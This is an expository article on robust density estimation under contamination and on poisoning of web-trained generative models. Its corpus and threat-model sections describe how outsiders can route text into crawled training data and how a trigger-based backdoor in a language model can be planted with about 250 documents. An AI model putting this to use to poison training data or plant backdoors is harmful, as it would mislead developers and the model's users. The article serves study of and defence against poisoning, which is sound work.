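# Robust density estimation and data poisoning of generative models trained on web data

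## Estimating a distribution from data that others can write

Robust density estimation is the branch of statistics that studies how well a probability distribution can be recovered from a sample when part of the sample comes from somewhere else. Data poisoning is a similar problem in security, in which someone adds or alters training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. Both problems arise with generative models, which produce text or images resembling their training data. Developers train these models largely on material from the public web, where strangers can publish and some have reasons to try to influence the model.

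### Densities, samples and generative models

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every event that could occur. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as the height of an adult, the distribution can be described by a curve called a probability density. The area under the curve over any interval equals the probability that the quantity falls in that interval. A sample is a set of n observations. The textbook assumption is that all of them are drawn from the same distribution and that none depends on any other. Density estimation means reconstructing the density from a sample (Chen, 2025, *Density Estimation*).

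The simplest method is the histogram, which divides the range into bins of width h and estimates the density in each bin as the share of the sample that falls there, divided by h. Narrow bins hold few points, so their heights vary by chance, but wide bins blur the shape of the density. A kernel estimator, which puts a smooth bump of width h on every data point and averages the bumps, requires the same choice of h. Both methods are nonparametric, meaning they do not assume that the density follows a formula with a few adjustable numbers, such as a bell curve. They usually assume only that the density is smooth to some degree.

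A generative model is also an estimate of a distribution, one that can be used to draw new examples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after any stretch of text. Multiplying these probabilities along a document gives the probability of the whole document, and picking tokens one at a time produces a new one. Because text is made of discrete symbols, the result is strictly a table of probabilities rather than a density, but the task is the same. Image models often work less directly. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network turns random numbers into images, while a discriminator network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. One can sample from a GAN without being able to write down its density. Singh, Uppal and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric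 Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses*, connected density estimation with the learning of such implicit models, so statistical limits on density estimation matter for these models too.

### Minimax risk and rates

Statisticians compare density estimates using a loss, which measures how far an estimate is from the true density. A common choice is the squared difference between the estimated and true densities, integrated over the whole range. Because the loss depends on a random sample, they look at the expected error, or risk, which is the average loss over all the samples that could have been drawn.

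Low risk on a single distribution proves little. A method that ignores the data and always answers "a bell curve centred at zero" is perfect when that happens to be true and useless otherwise. The standard remedy is to judge each method by its worst case. The lecture notes *Minimax Theory* define the minimax risk in a form that, for densities, reads

R(n) = inf over p̂ of sup over p of E[ d(p̂, p) ].

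Here d(p̂, p) is the loss of the estimate p̂ when the true density is p, and E averages it over samples of size n. The supremum over an agreed class of densities is a method's worst-case expected error, and the infimum over all methods is the lowest worst-case error possible. This is the minimax risk, which measures the difficulty of the problem itself.

The exact minimax risk can rarely be computed, so proofs bound it from above and below. The worst-case error of any particular estimator is an upper bound, since the best estimator can do no worse. A lower bound comes from finding two or more densities that are a distance s apart but that no test can reliably tell apart from their samples. Any estimator must then err by at least a fixed fraction of s on at least one of them. When both bounds shrink at the same rate as n grows, that rate is the minimax rate.

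A rate of n^(−1/2) means that the error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Suppose half of all web pages are in English and someone estimates this share from a random sample. The typical error is 0.5/√n, which is 0.005 for 10,000 pages and 0.0005 for a million, so a hundred times as much data reduces the error by a factor of ten. Rates leave out constants such as the 0.5, so a rate alone is not enough to calculate how many observations a given accuracy requires.

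Densities are harder to estimate than single numbers. Take a density on the interval from 0 to 1 whose second derivative stays bounded. The squared error of a kernel estimator has a part due to blur, of order h⁴, and a part due to chance, of order 1/(nh). Setting h = n^(−1/5) makes the two equal, and both are then of order n^(−4/5). *Minimax Theory* gives the matching lower bound, so no cleverer method improves on this rate. (It refers to squared error; the figure to set beside n^(−1/2) is its square root, n^(−2/5), which is slower.)

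If the data have d dimensions and the density has β bounded derivatives, the squared error shrinks with sample size n at the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)). For β = 2, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data in one dimension and about 3,200 times as much in ten. This factor keeps growing with d, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

All of this assumes that the whole sample comes from the target distribution P. Suppose instead that a fixed fraction ε of it, called the contamination fraction, comes from an unknown outlier distribution G. A standard estimator then converges to the mixture (1−ε)P + εG rather than to P, so a larger sample does not by itself remove the error. *Robust Density Estimation under Besov IPMs* (Uppal, Singh and Póczos, 2020) extends the minimax risk to this case by taking the worst case over both the target and the outlier distribution,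 so the risk depends on ε as well as on the sample size n.

### From web page to training corpus

For a language model, the sample is a corpus of documents, most of which usually come from a crawl, in which an automated program follows links and stores the pages it finds. Open corpora usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical next steps: software extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, applies rules of thumb about quality and removes near-duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the whole process, from crawl to final corpus, with counts.

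| Stage | What the developers do | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and extraction | Take 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to the end of 2024, and turn the pages into plain text | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filtering | Drop blocklisted sites, spam, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Keep one copy of each identical document | 12.8 billion |
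| Near-duplicate removal | Keep the most recent of several almost identical documents | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | Cut long strings that recur across the corpus | 9.7 billion |
| Selection and mixing | Sort by topic and estimated quality, then sample | 3.15 billion |

Common Crawl pages make up 76.1 percent of the tokens in the final mix; academic papers, code and other sources supply the rest. Training then adjusts the model, batch by batch, until it predicts these tokens well.

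Developers filter, deduplicate and mix web data in different ways. *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact duplicates straight after extraction and the language check, reducing 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion before most other filtering. These choices affect contamination because ε describes the finished training data, not the web. A filter can remove a larger or smaller share of outliers than of ordinary pages. Deduplication reduces a thousand copies of a text to one, while mixing can add copies. The Olmo developers illustrate their method with a scheme that discards the lowest-rated 40 percent of documents and repeats the top 5 percent seven times.

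Outsiders can add text to this corpus by commenting on news sites and blogs, editing wikis, or setting up their own sites. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes another route in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Some publishers release a dataset as a list of web addresses, and the content at an address can change when the domain changes hands. None of these routes gives an outsider direct access to the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three conditions for an outsider's text to reach it. A page must accept the text, the crawler and the extraction software must preserve it, and the filters must let it through. Site owners control the first condition, and crawl operators and model developers control the others, so for the outsider, whether the text reaches the training data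 is a matter of chance.

The filters can also miss fluent text that is deliberately wrong because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the usual pipeline assumes that a document's surface quality reflects its content. Some developers also assess the content directly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes language models fine-tuned to score each document on factual accuracy, among other criteria, though a scoring model can judge only against what it has learned.

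### Accidents, poison and backdoors

Most flaws in a web corpus are accidental, such as menus that the extraction software misclassified as prose, garbled characters, and machine-generated product listings. These flaws don't adapt to what the developers do. Poisoning is deliberate, so a contributor can study how the filters work and choose a text for its effect on the model.

Deliberate poisoning is not always easy to distinguish from incidental contamination. Zhang and colleagues describe crawler tarpits, which serve an AI company's crawler an endless maze of generated pages to use up its time and bandwidth. Any harm to a model is a by-product. They also describe data-poisoning services that return text and code which read normally but contain deliberate errors. The mixture formula treats both kinds of output as draws from G, regardless of intent, and the theory allows for malice by considering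 the worst-case G.

Attacks also differ in the damage they are meant to do. NIST uses the term availability poisoning for attacks that degrade the model on all inputs alike. Ordinary performance tests tend to expose these attacks. Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on a small number of chosen inputs, such as questions about one company. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a small patch of pixels for an image model or a phrase for a language model. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts attacks that lower overall performance with backdoors, which are hard to notice because they leave accuracy on clean inputs intact.

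Much of this vocabulary comes from research on classifiers, where the planted behaviour is a wrong label. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the vocabulary fits generative models imperfectly. A language model has no single correct output, so researchers must first decide what counts as the planted behaviour. One of the backdoors that Souly, Rando and colleagues use in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) makes a model switch from English to German. The attack success rate is then the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model switches. Two other measures cover inputs without the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of these on which the model stays in English, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a similar but different string.

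### What an attacker can change, know and want

Security researchers state their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows and what the attacker wants. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data and the model in full, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing about either. A claim that a system is safe, or that an attack works, means little unless all three assumptions are stated.

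Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training documents at will and wants a backdoor that stays hidden when the trigger is absent. Graf and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can use the web only as an ordinary visitor or author does, has no access to the training data or the model, and does not know which pages the crawler will visit. This attacker can still run the filtering tools that developers have published, and may aim to plant claims or recommendations that will reach the model's users, or to make the model worse.

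One can also read the statistical setting of Uppal and colleagues as a threat model. The adversary controls a share ε of the data and may choose the outlier distribution G with full knowledge of the true distribution and the estimator. Every document, good or bad, is then drawn independently from the mixture. The adversary never sees the clean sample and cannot tailor one bad document to another. It tries to push the estimate as far as possible from the true distribution, as measured by the chosen loss.

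Statistical guarantees against this adversary are sharp, with upper and lower bounds that agree up to logarithmic factors, but an attacker on the web can differ from it. A web attacker controls a number of poisoned documents, m, which makes up a smaller fraction ε of the data as the corpus grows. Yet Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor across the model sizes they trained. The attacker can also read the clean pages first and write the poisoned ones as a coordinated set, which is impossible if the poison consists of independent draws from a fixed G. Finally, the guarantees bound a distance between whole distributions, while the attacker may care only about a backdoor's effect on inputs that almost nobody else will type.

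## The Huber contamination model and stronger versions of it

The mixture (1−ε)P + εG is decades older than data poisoning. Statisticians devised it for measurement errors, where most observations follow a bell curve and a few are far off for unrecorded reasons. In 1960 John Tukey showed how much a small fraction of such observations can harm an estimate. Frank Hampel's 1973 survey *Robust Estimation* describes Tukey's example, a standard normal distribution in which a small fraction ε of the observations, up to about a tenth, comes from a normal distribution three times as wide. On clean data the sample mean is the best estimate of the centre, with a variance of 1/n, compared with roughly 1.57/n for the median of a large sample. At ε = 0.1 both variances are about 1.8/n, so contaminating a tenth of the observations removes the mean's advantage. Hampel considered these fractions realistic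 but the outliers too mild.

Tukey's outliers followed a known distribution. In 1964 the Swiss statistician Peter Huber treated that distribution as unknown and looked for the estimate of the centre with the smallest worst-case variance. The resulting estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. It averages the points near the centre and limits the influence of distant ones. In 1965 Huber studied how to test which of two distributions, P₀ or P₁, produced a contaminated sample. The classical test multiplies the density ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) over all observations x, so a single observation with an enormous ratio can decide the result. Huber's optimal test first restricts every ratio to a range with a lower and an upper limit. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) describe it as a clipped likelihood ratio test in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*.

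### What the model assumes

In Huber's model, each observation is drawn independently, from G with probability ε and from P otherwise, and we don't see which observations came from G. ε need only be an upper bound on the contamination, because G can itself consist partly of P. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) use this in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* to show that any mixture possible at one contamination fraction is also possible at every larger one. For the same reason, nobody can work out the true ε from the data without knowing something about G.

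The draws are independent, so the number of outliers is random. In a sample of 10,000 with ε = 0.01, the expected number is 100, and fewer than one sample in 500 contains more than 130. The adversary cannot coordinate the outliers and must choose G without seeing the sample.

Finally, the adversary can only add observations. The clean observations remain a fair sample from P, and the density of the mixture is everywhere at least (1−ε) times that of P. The adversary can make something look more common than it is, but cannot make any kind of ordinary observation disappear. Posting a new web page fits this assumption, but overwriting a wiki article does not.

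Beyond that, G is almost unrestricted. Chen and colleagues allow G to be any probability distribution, including one that puts all the outliers on a single value. Uppal and colleagues require G to have a density and to lie within a bounded region.

### Why infinite data do not reveal the target

Even an unlimited sample from the mixture does not determine P. Statisticians measure this ambiguity with the total variation distance, TV(P₁, P₂), the largest difference between an event's probability under P₁ and its probability under P₂. It equals half the area between their density curves and ranges from 0 to 1.

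Suppose ε = 0.1 and observations lie between 0 and 1. One possible target, P₁, is uniform, with density 1. Another, P₂, has density 11/9 below one half and 7/9 above it.

| Target | Outliers | Mixture density, left half | Mixture density, right half |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | Uniform on the left half (density 2 there) | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| P₂ | Uniform on the right half (density 2 there) | 0.9 × 11/9 = 1.1 | 0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.9 |

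The two mixtures are identical, with 55 percent of the observations in the left half, and more data only confirm that figure.

The distance between P₁ and P₂ is 1/9, which is ε/(1−ε) for ε = 0.1. In the covariance paper, Chen and colleagues show that the construction works for any two targets at a distance of ε/(1−ε). If the target is P₁, the adversary places outliers where p₂ exceeds p₁, in proportion to the excess. If it is P₂, the adversary does the reverse. Either way the mixture has the density

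(1−ε) · max(p₁, p₂).

If the total variation distance between the targets is less than ε/(1−ε), the adversary needs only some of the outliers to make them indistinguishable and can draw the rest from the target itself. If the distance is greater than ε/(1−ε), no mixture is compatible with both targets. Such a mixture would need a density of at least (1−ε) · max(p₁, p₂) everywhere, but this lower bound integrates to (1−ε)(1 + TV(P₁, P₂)), which is greater than 1.

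Any single estimate must therefore be at least half of 1/9 away from at least one of P₁ and P₂, so at ε = 0.1 the worst-case error in total variation is at least 1/18, about 0.056, for every sample size. At ε = 0.01 the bound is about 0.005. Assuming smooth densities does not remove the problem. Liu and Gao (2018), in *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, build pairs of smooth targets and smooth outlier densities that give the same mixture, by adding a small ripple to the target and subtracting it from the outlier density.

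The largest distance at which two targets can be confused grows faster than ε. It is 0.33 at ε = 1/4, 0.67 at ε = 2/5, and 1 at ε = 1/2. Any two targets can be confused at ε = 1/2, since no two distributions are more than 1 apart. If half the data is drawn from P₁ and half from P₂, either half could be the contamination, and the data can't show which.

The limit of one half depends on G being arbitrary. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) studies a weaker adversary, who corrupts the responses in a regression by adding noise that is independent of the explanatory variables. In this setting, the estimate can converge to the truth even if most of the responses are corrupted.

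Some estimators can fail when well under half of the data is contaminated. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of outliers that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. A single outlier can do this to the sample mean. Tukey's median, which extends the median to several dimensions by finding the point that lies deepest in the data, has a breakdown point of at most one third.

An estimator can have a high breakdown point and still have a large error at contamination levels below it. Taking the median of each coordinate separately has a breakdown point of one half, which is higher than that of Tukey's median. But Chen and colleagues show that for a bell-shaped distribution in p dimensions, contamination can cause a squared error of order pε² in the coordinatewise median, compared with ε² for Tukey's, a factor of 100 in 100 dimensions. This is one reason to study how the error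 depends on ε as well as when an estimator breaks down.

### Adversaries who remove, coordinate or replace

Several other models relax Huber's assumptions one at a time. The smallest change is to fix the number of outliers. In *Robust density estimation over star-shaped density classes*, Liu and Neykov (2025) assume that exactly a fraction ε of the observations is corrupted. For large samples, this differs little from Huber's random count, because a slightly larger ε covers nearly all of the fluctuation. But their model also allows the corruption to replace clean observations with arbitrary values, which makes it stronger than Huber's.

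Total variation contamination lets the adversary remove probability as well as add it. The data still come independently from one distribution Q, but Q can be any distribution within total variation distance ε of the target P. This includes every Huber mixture, because (1−ε)P + εG differs from P by ε(G−P), which is at most ε in total variation. It also includes distributions that are not Huber mixtures with the same ε. For example, let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and Q uniform on the interval from 0 to 0.9. The distance between them is 0.1, but Q puts no probability above 0.9, whereas a Huber mixture with ε = 0.1 would keep at least nine tenths of the probability that P puts there.

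A different extension keeps the adversary blind to the sample but allows coordination. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), the oblivious adversary may choose the bad points jointly, and Huber's model is the special case in which they must be independent of each other. (Other authors use "oblivious" for any contamination fixed before the sample is drawn.)

The adaptive adversary, known in much of the computer science literature as the strong contamination model, has the most freedom. After n clean points are drawn, the adversary inspects all of them and replaces up to εn with arbitrary points. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that this amounts to both removing and adding points after seeing the sample. For instance, an adversary could replace the few clean documents that contradict a false claim with documents that support it.

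| Model | Sees the clean sample first | Can remove clean points | Can coordinate bad points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | No | No | No |
| Oblivious, with joint choice | No | No | Yes |
| Total variation | No | Yes, by lowering their probability | No |
| Adaptive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The adaptive model contains the others, apart from a small adjustment for random counts. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves this for total variation contamination using a coupling, which is a way of drawing two random quantities jointly. If P and Q are at most ε/2 apart, one can draw X from P and Y from Q so that they differ with probability at most ε/2. An adaptive adversary who sees the clean values X can replace each one that differs from its paired Y with that Y, which turns the data into a sample from Q. The number of replacements varies, but for large samples it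 stays within the adversary's allowance of εn with probability at least 95%. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) defines the adaptive adversary's allowance so that contamination fixed in advance is an exact special case.

Total variation contamination and the coordinated oblivious model both contain Huber's model, but neither contains the other. Containment proves only that the adaptive adversary is at least as strong, but whether seeing the sample helps depends on the problem. None of these models covers an adversary who moves every point slightly, because they all limit how many points can change.

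### The price of contamination

The identifiability argument leads to a general lower bound on the minimax risk. If two targets within ε/(1−ε) of each other can produce the same data, no estimator can avoid an error comparable to the loss between them. In the covariance paper Chen and colleagues define the largest such loss,

ω(ε) = sup { L(P₁, P₂) : TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε/(1−ε) },

where L is the chosen loss and both targets belong to the agreed class. They call ω(ε) the modulus of continuity, and prove that, up to a constant,

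R(n, ε) ≥ max { R(n, 0), ω(ε) }.

R(n, 0) is the minimax risk on clean data, which falls as the sample size n grows. The term ω(ε) does not depend on n. The maximum of the two terms has the same rate as their sum, so the bound amounts to the clean rate plus an error from contamination.

The error that contamination adds depends on how the loss treats distributions that are close in total variation. If the loss is the squared total variation distance, ω(ε) is of order ε². It can be much larger if the loss measures the error at the worst single point, because a tall, narrow spike has little area and so adds little to the total variation distance. In a related problem, recovering a smooth curve from noisy observations, Chen and colleagues find that contamination adds a squared worst-point error of order ε^(4β/(2β+1)), where β measures smoothness. For β = 1 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants,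 the error before squaring is around 0.01, ten times the figure for total variation.

Restricting the class of target distributions can reduce the error that contamination forces. The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities, can be as large as √ε for distributions that are only ε apart in total variation. Jung and Gao (2026), in *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures*, study mixtures of Gaussians that have equal width and centres in a bounded region. For these targets, the forced Hellinger error is of order ε^(1−c/log log(1/ε)), with c bounded above and below by positive constants. The exponent approaches 1 as ε becomes very small, so the error is eventually much closer to ε than to √ε.

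### A tournament between all candidates

In their general theory paper, Chen and colleagues construct an estimator that achieves the lower bound for total variation loss. They start with a cover, a finite list of candidate distributions such that every possible target is within distance δ of at least one of them. They then use the data to compare every pair of candidates and select the one that wins the most comparisons.

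Each comparison uses a test called the Scheffé estimate. For candidates P₀ and P₁, let A be the set of values where p₀ is larger than p₁. This is the set whose probability differs most between the two candidates. The test calculates the share of the sample that falls in A and selects the candidate whose predicted share is closer to it. An outlier counts as only one observation inside or outside A, however extreme its value, so contamination shifts the expected share by at most ε. A likelihood ratio lacks this protection because one outlier can outweigh all the other observations.

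If the two candidates are more than 2ε apart, the probabilities of error under the two hypotheses add up to at most

4 · exp( −½ n (TV(P₀, P₁) − 2ε)² ).

With ε = 0.1, a distance of 0.3 and 2,000 observations, this is about 0.0002. The guarantee does not apply to the earlier pair of targets, because they are only 1/9 apart. For that pair, A is the right half of the interval, which has probability 0.5 under P₁ and 0.389 under P₂. The observed share in A converges to 0.45 whichever target is true. This is closer to 0.5, so the test chooses P₁ even when P₂ is true.

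The test does not use ε, an advantage over Huber's clipped test, whose limits depend on it. If M(δ) is the smallest number of candidates in a cover of accuracy δ, the tournament's squared total variation error is at most of order

max { min over δ of [ log M(δ)/n + δ² ], ε² }.

A finer cover approximates the target better but contains more candidates, which makes a wrong choice more likely. Minimizing over δ balances these two effects. For a density on the interval from 0 to 1 with smoothness β, the resulting rate is the larger of n^(−2β/(2β+1)) and ε². The first term is the rate without contamination, so contamination slows the rate only when ε² exceeds that term.

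The clean rate still holds as long as the expected number of outliers is at most of order n^((β+1)/(2β+1)). Ignoring constants, for β = 2 that is about 4,000 outliers in a million observations, or 0.4 percent, and about 250,000 in a billion, or 0.025 percent. The tolerable number rises with the sample size, but the tolerable fraction falls because the estimation error from clean data alone is smaller in a larger sample.

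The tournament cannot be run in practice, as Uppal and colleagues point out, because it tests every pair of candidates in the cover. The logarithm of M(δ) is of order δ^(−1/β), and the best δ is of order n^(−β/(2β+1)). For β = 1 and a million observations, δ is about 0.01 and the logarithm is about 100. Ignoring constants, this gives about 10⁴³ candidates and more than 10⁸⁶ pairs, for a density in one dimension. The tournament therefore shows what accuracy is possible with the data, but not what a practical algorithm can achieve.

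Chen and colleagues say that their general upper bound has a matching lower bound, citing earlier work for the clean part, but Liu and Neykov write that they do not know how to derive a lower bound in that form. Their objection concerns the general formula. For smooth densities, the clean rate has its own classical lower bound, and the identifiability argument gives the ε² term.

Their own result uses the squared L₂ loss, the integrated squared difference between two densities, and allows up to a third of the observations to be corrupted. It assumes that the densities lie between two positive constants and that the class is star-shaped, meaning that it contains a centre density whose mixtures with any other member are also in the class. To compare two densities, the estimator splits the data into 3εn groups, finds which density makes each group's observations more likely, and takes a majority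 vote. If 100 of 3,000 observations are corrupted, there are 300 groups of ten. The corrupted points can fall in at most 100 of these groups, so at least 200 contain only clean data.

The squared L₂ error has a part that remains without contamination, set by how many distinguishable densities the class contains close to any one member, and a contamination part of order at most ε. This bound is larger than the ε² of Chen and colleagues because they square the total variation distance instead. Liu and Neykov compare the uniform density with one that is 1/2 on a strip of width ε/2 at the left edge, 3/2 on an equal strip at the right edge, and 1 in between. The total variation distance between them is ε/4, so its square is ε²/16. The squared L₂ distance is ε/4, because it squares the difference in height but not the width of the strips. In classes that contain such pairs, the upper and lower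 bounds agree up to constants, and a contamination error of order ε is unavoidable. The contamination error may be smaller in a class that excludes sharp local changes, though for small ε the lower bound never falls below order ε².

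## Integral probability metrics and the rates without outliers

The choice of loss affects both the unavoidable error from contamination and the difficulty of estimating a density from clean data. Most common losses, including total variation, are special cases of one formula, so a single theorem can give the rates for all of them.

### One formula for many distances

One way to compare two distributions P and Q is to choose a function f, work out its average under each, and take the difference. An integral probability metric (IPM) is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class F can produce:

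d(P, Q) = sup over f in F of | E_P[ f(X) ] − E_Q[ f(X) ] |.

The members of F are called test functions, and the choice of F determines the distance. If F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, the distance is total variation, because the best test function is 1 on the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions and 0 elsewhere. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) uses values from −1 to 1, which doubles the distance but leaves the rates unchanged.

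If F contains the functions whose slope is never steeper than 1, the IPM is the Wasserstein distance. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because it equals the least work needed to turn P into Q by moving probability, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, for one-dimensional data, uses only functions that are 1 up to some point and 0 beyond it, so it is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. The L^p distance is the p-th root of the integral of |difference between the densities|^p. Its test functions are those with L^p′ norm at most 1, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1.

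The maximum mean discrepancy uses a kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two points are, such as a bell curve in the distance between them. Its test functions are weighted sums of kernels centered at different points, and limits of such sums, with a bound on their overall size. The best test function has a closed form, and the squared distance is E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y), where X and X′ are drawn from P and Y and Y′ from Q, all independently.

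An example shows how much these distances can differ. Let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Divide the interval into an even number of strips of width w, and let Q have density 2 on the odd-numbered strips and 0 on the others. The function that is 1 on the odd-numbered strips and 0 on the others has average 1 under Q and 1/2 under P, so the total variation distance is 1/2, however many strips there are.

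The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is exactly w/2. Shifting the contents of every even-numbered strip left by w turns P into Q. This moves half of the probability a distance w, so the average distance moved is w/2. No transport plan has a smaller average, because the function f(x) = x has slope 1 and its mean is 1/2 under P and 1/2 − w/2 under Q.

| Distance | Test functions | 2 strips | 128 strips |
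|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Values between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wasserstein | Slope at most 1 | 0.25 | 0.0039 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 1 up to some point, 0 beyond | 0.5 | 0.0078 |
| L² | Square integrates to at most 1 | 1 | 1 |

Total variation and L² ignore how far probability has moved. The Wasserstein distance accounts for it, so it barely changes when probability moves only short distances, even if half of the interval is left empty. A guarantee in one kind of distance can therefore imply little about the other kind.

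The difference also affects which estimates are usable. The simplest is the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each observation and converges to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. Its total variation distance from any distribution with a density, however, is 1 at every sample size, because the test function can be 1 on the observed points and 0 everywhere else.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of two densities, is not an IPM. It belongs to a family called φ-divergences, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is the only non-trivial member of that family that is also an IPM. Rates for IPMs therefore do not automatically apply to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

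### Wavelets and Besov spaces

To treat all these losses together, the theory needs a common way to describe how rough a density or a test function is. It uses wavelets, small localized waves that come in a range of widths. The oldest and simplest are the Haar wavelets. On the interval from 0 to 1, they start with a constant function equal to 1, called the father wavelet. The mother wavelet ψ is +1 on the left half of the interval and −1 on the right half. Shrinking and shifting ψ produces all the others:

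ψ_jk(x) = 2^(j/2) · ψ(2^j x − k), for k = 0, 1, …, 2^j − 1.

At level j there are 2^j wavelets side by side, each 2^(−j) wide. The factor 2^(j/2) makes the square of each wavelet integrate to 1. Any density with a finite L² norm is a sum of these functions, each multiplied by a coefficient

β_jk = ∫ ψ_jk(x) p(x) dx.

For Haar wavelets the coefficient is the probability of the left half of the wavelet's interval minus that of the right half, multiplied by 2^(j/2). A density equal to 3/2 on the left half of the unit interval and 1/2 on the right has β = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the mother wavelet and zero for all finer ones. The density with 128 strips is the uniform density plus all 64 wavelets of level 6, each with a coefficient of 1/8.

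Smooth densities have small coefficients at fine levels, because neighbouring halves of a narrow interval have almost the same probability. A Besov space turns this into a definition of smoothness. Let β_j be the list of all coefficients at level j, and let ‖β_j‖_p be the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values raised to the power p (for p = ∞, the largest absolute value). In D dimensions, a function in a Besov space of smoothness σ satisfies

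2^( j(σ + D/2 − D/p) ) · ‖β_j‖_p ≤ L at every level j,

for some constant L, with a similar bound on the coarsest coefficients. The full definition has a third index, q, for combining the levels, and the condition above is the case q = ∞. The index q does not appear in the rates. Haar wavelets jump, so they cannot measure higher degrees of smoothness, and the theorems use smoother relatives such as Daubechies wavelets.

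The number σ acts as the number of derivatives, and p determines whether the density must be equally smooth everywhere. For example, when D = 1, ripples at level 10 are each about a thousandth of the interval wide. If σ = 1, L = 1 and p = ∞, no ripple may be higher than 2^(−10), about 0.001. If p = 2 instead, the same limit applies when all 1,024 ripples are present, but a ripple on its own may reach 2^(−5), about 0.03. A small p thus admits densities that are smooth almost everywhere and have a few abrupt features. Densities of bounded variation, whose total rise and fall is limited but which may jump, correspond to σ = 1 and p = 1. The case p = ∞ gives the Hölder classes, in which the same degree of smoothness holds at every point.

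The density lies in a Besov space with smoothness σ_g and index p_g, and the test functions lie in another with smoothness σ_d and index p_d. (The subscripts stand for the generator and discriminator of a GAN, whose discriminator supplies the test functions.) Up to constant factors, total variation corresponds to σ_d = 0 and p_d = ∞, the Wasserstein distance to σ_d = 1 and p_d = ∞, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to σ_d = 1 and p_d = 1. For the L^p distances, σ_d is 0 and p_d is the conjugate index p′.

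A loss with smoother test functions gives less weight to fine detail. If two densities differ by ripples of height 1 across the whole of level j, their distance is of order 2^(−jσ_d). The strips follow this rule exactly. Increasing the number of strips from 2 (level 0) to 128 (level 6) leaves the total variation distance unchanged and divides the Wasserstein distance by 2⁶ = 64.

### The thresholding estimator

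A wavelet coefficient is the average of ψ_jk(X) over the distribution, so the natural estimate of it is the average over the sample. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many coefficients and only n observations. Donoho, Johnstone and colleagues (1996), in *Density Estimation by Wavelet Thresholding*, proposed the following procedure:

1. For each wavelet, compute the average of ψ_jk(X_i) over the n observations. Call it β̂_jk.
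2. Keep all the averages up to a coarse level j₀.
3. Between j₀ and a finer level j₁, keep an average only if its absolute value exceeds K√(j/n), where K is a constant, and set it to zero otherwise.
4. Drop everything finer than j₁, and add up the remaining wavelets, each multiplied by its coefficient.

Unlike the tournament between all candidates, this estimator is practical to compute. Uppal and colleagues note that a fast wavelet transform computes it in time proportional to n. Contamination affects the result because outliers enter each average like any other observation.

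The threshold is based on the size of the noise. Each average has a random error of order 1/√n, about 0.001 for a million observations. Level 10 has 1,024 coefficients, and even if every true coefficient is zero, the largest random error will be several times the typical one. The largest error at level j grows roughly like √j, so a threshold of K√(j/n) removes nearly all pure noise at every level. It also removes true coefficients that fall below it, but setting them to zero adds little more error than estimating them would.

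A linear estimator has no such step. It is defined as a sum of n terms, each depending on a single observation. Histograms and kernel estimators with a fixed width are linear, as is a wavelet series that keeps every coefficient up to some level and none beyond (the case j₀ = j₁). Thresholding makes an estimator nonlinear because whether it keeps one observation's contribution to a fine wavelet depends on all the other observations.

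The levels j₀ and j₁ depend on the smoothness of the density, which is unknown in practice. Donoho and colleagues showed that one can instead use a fixed, wide range of levels, from 2^j = n^(1/(1+2r₀)) up to n/log n, where r₀ is the greatest smoothness to allow for. For the L^p losses in one dimension, this version is within logarithmic factors of the best rate for every smoothness up to r₀, but its constant K still depends on the loss and on the size of the Besov ball.

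### Three terms in the clean rate

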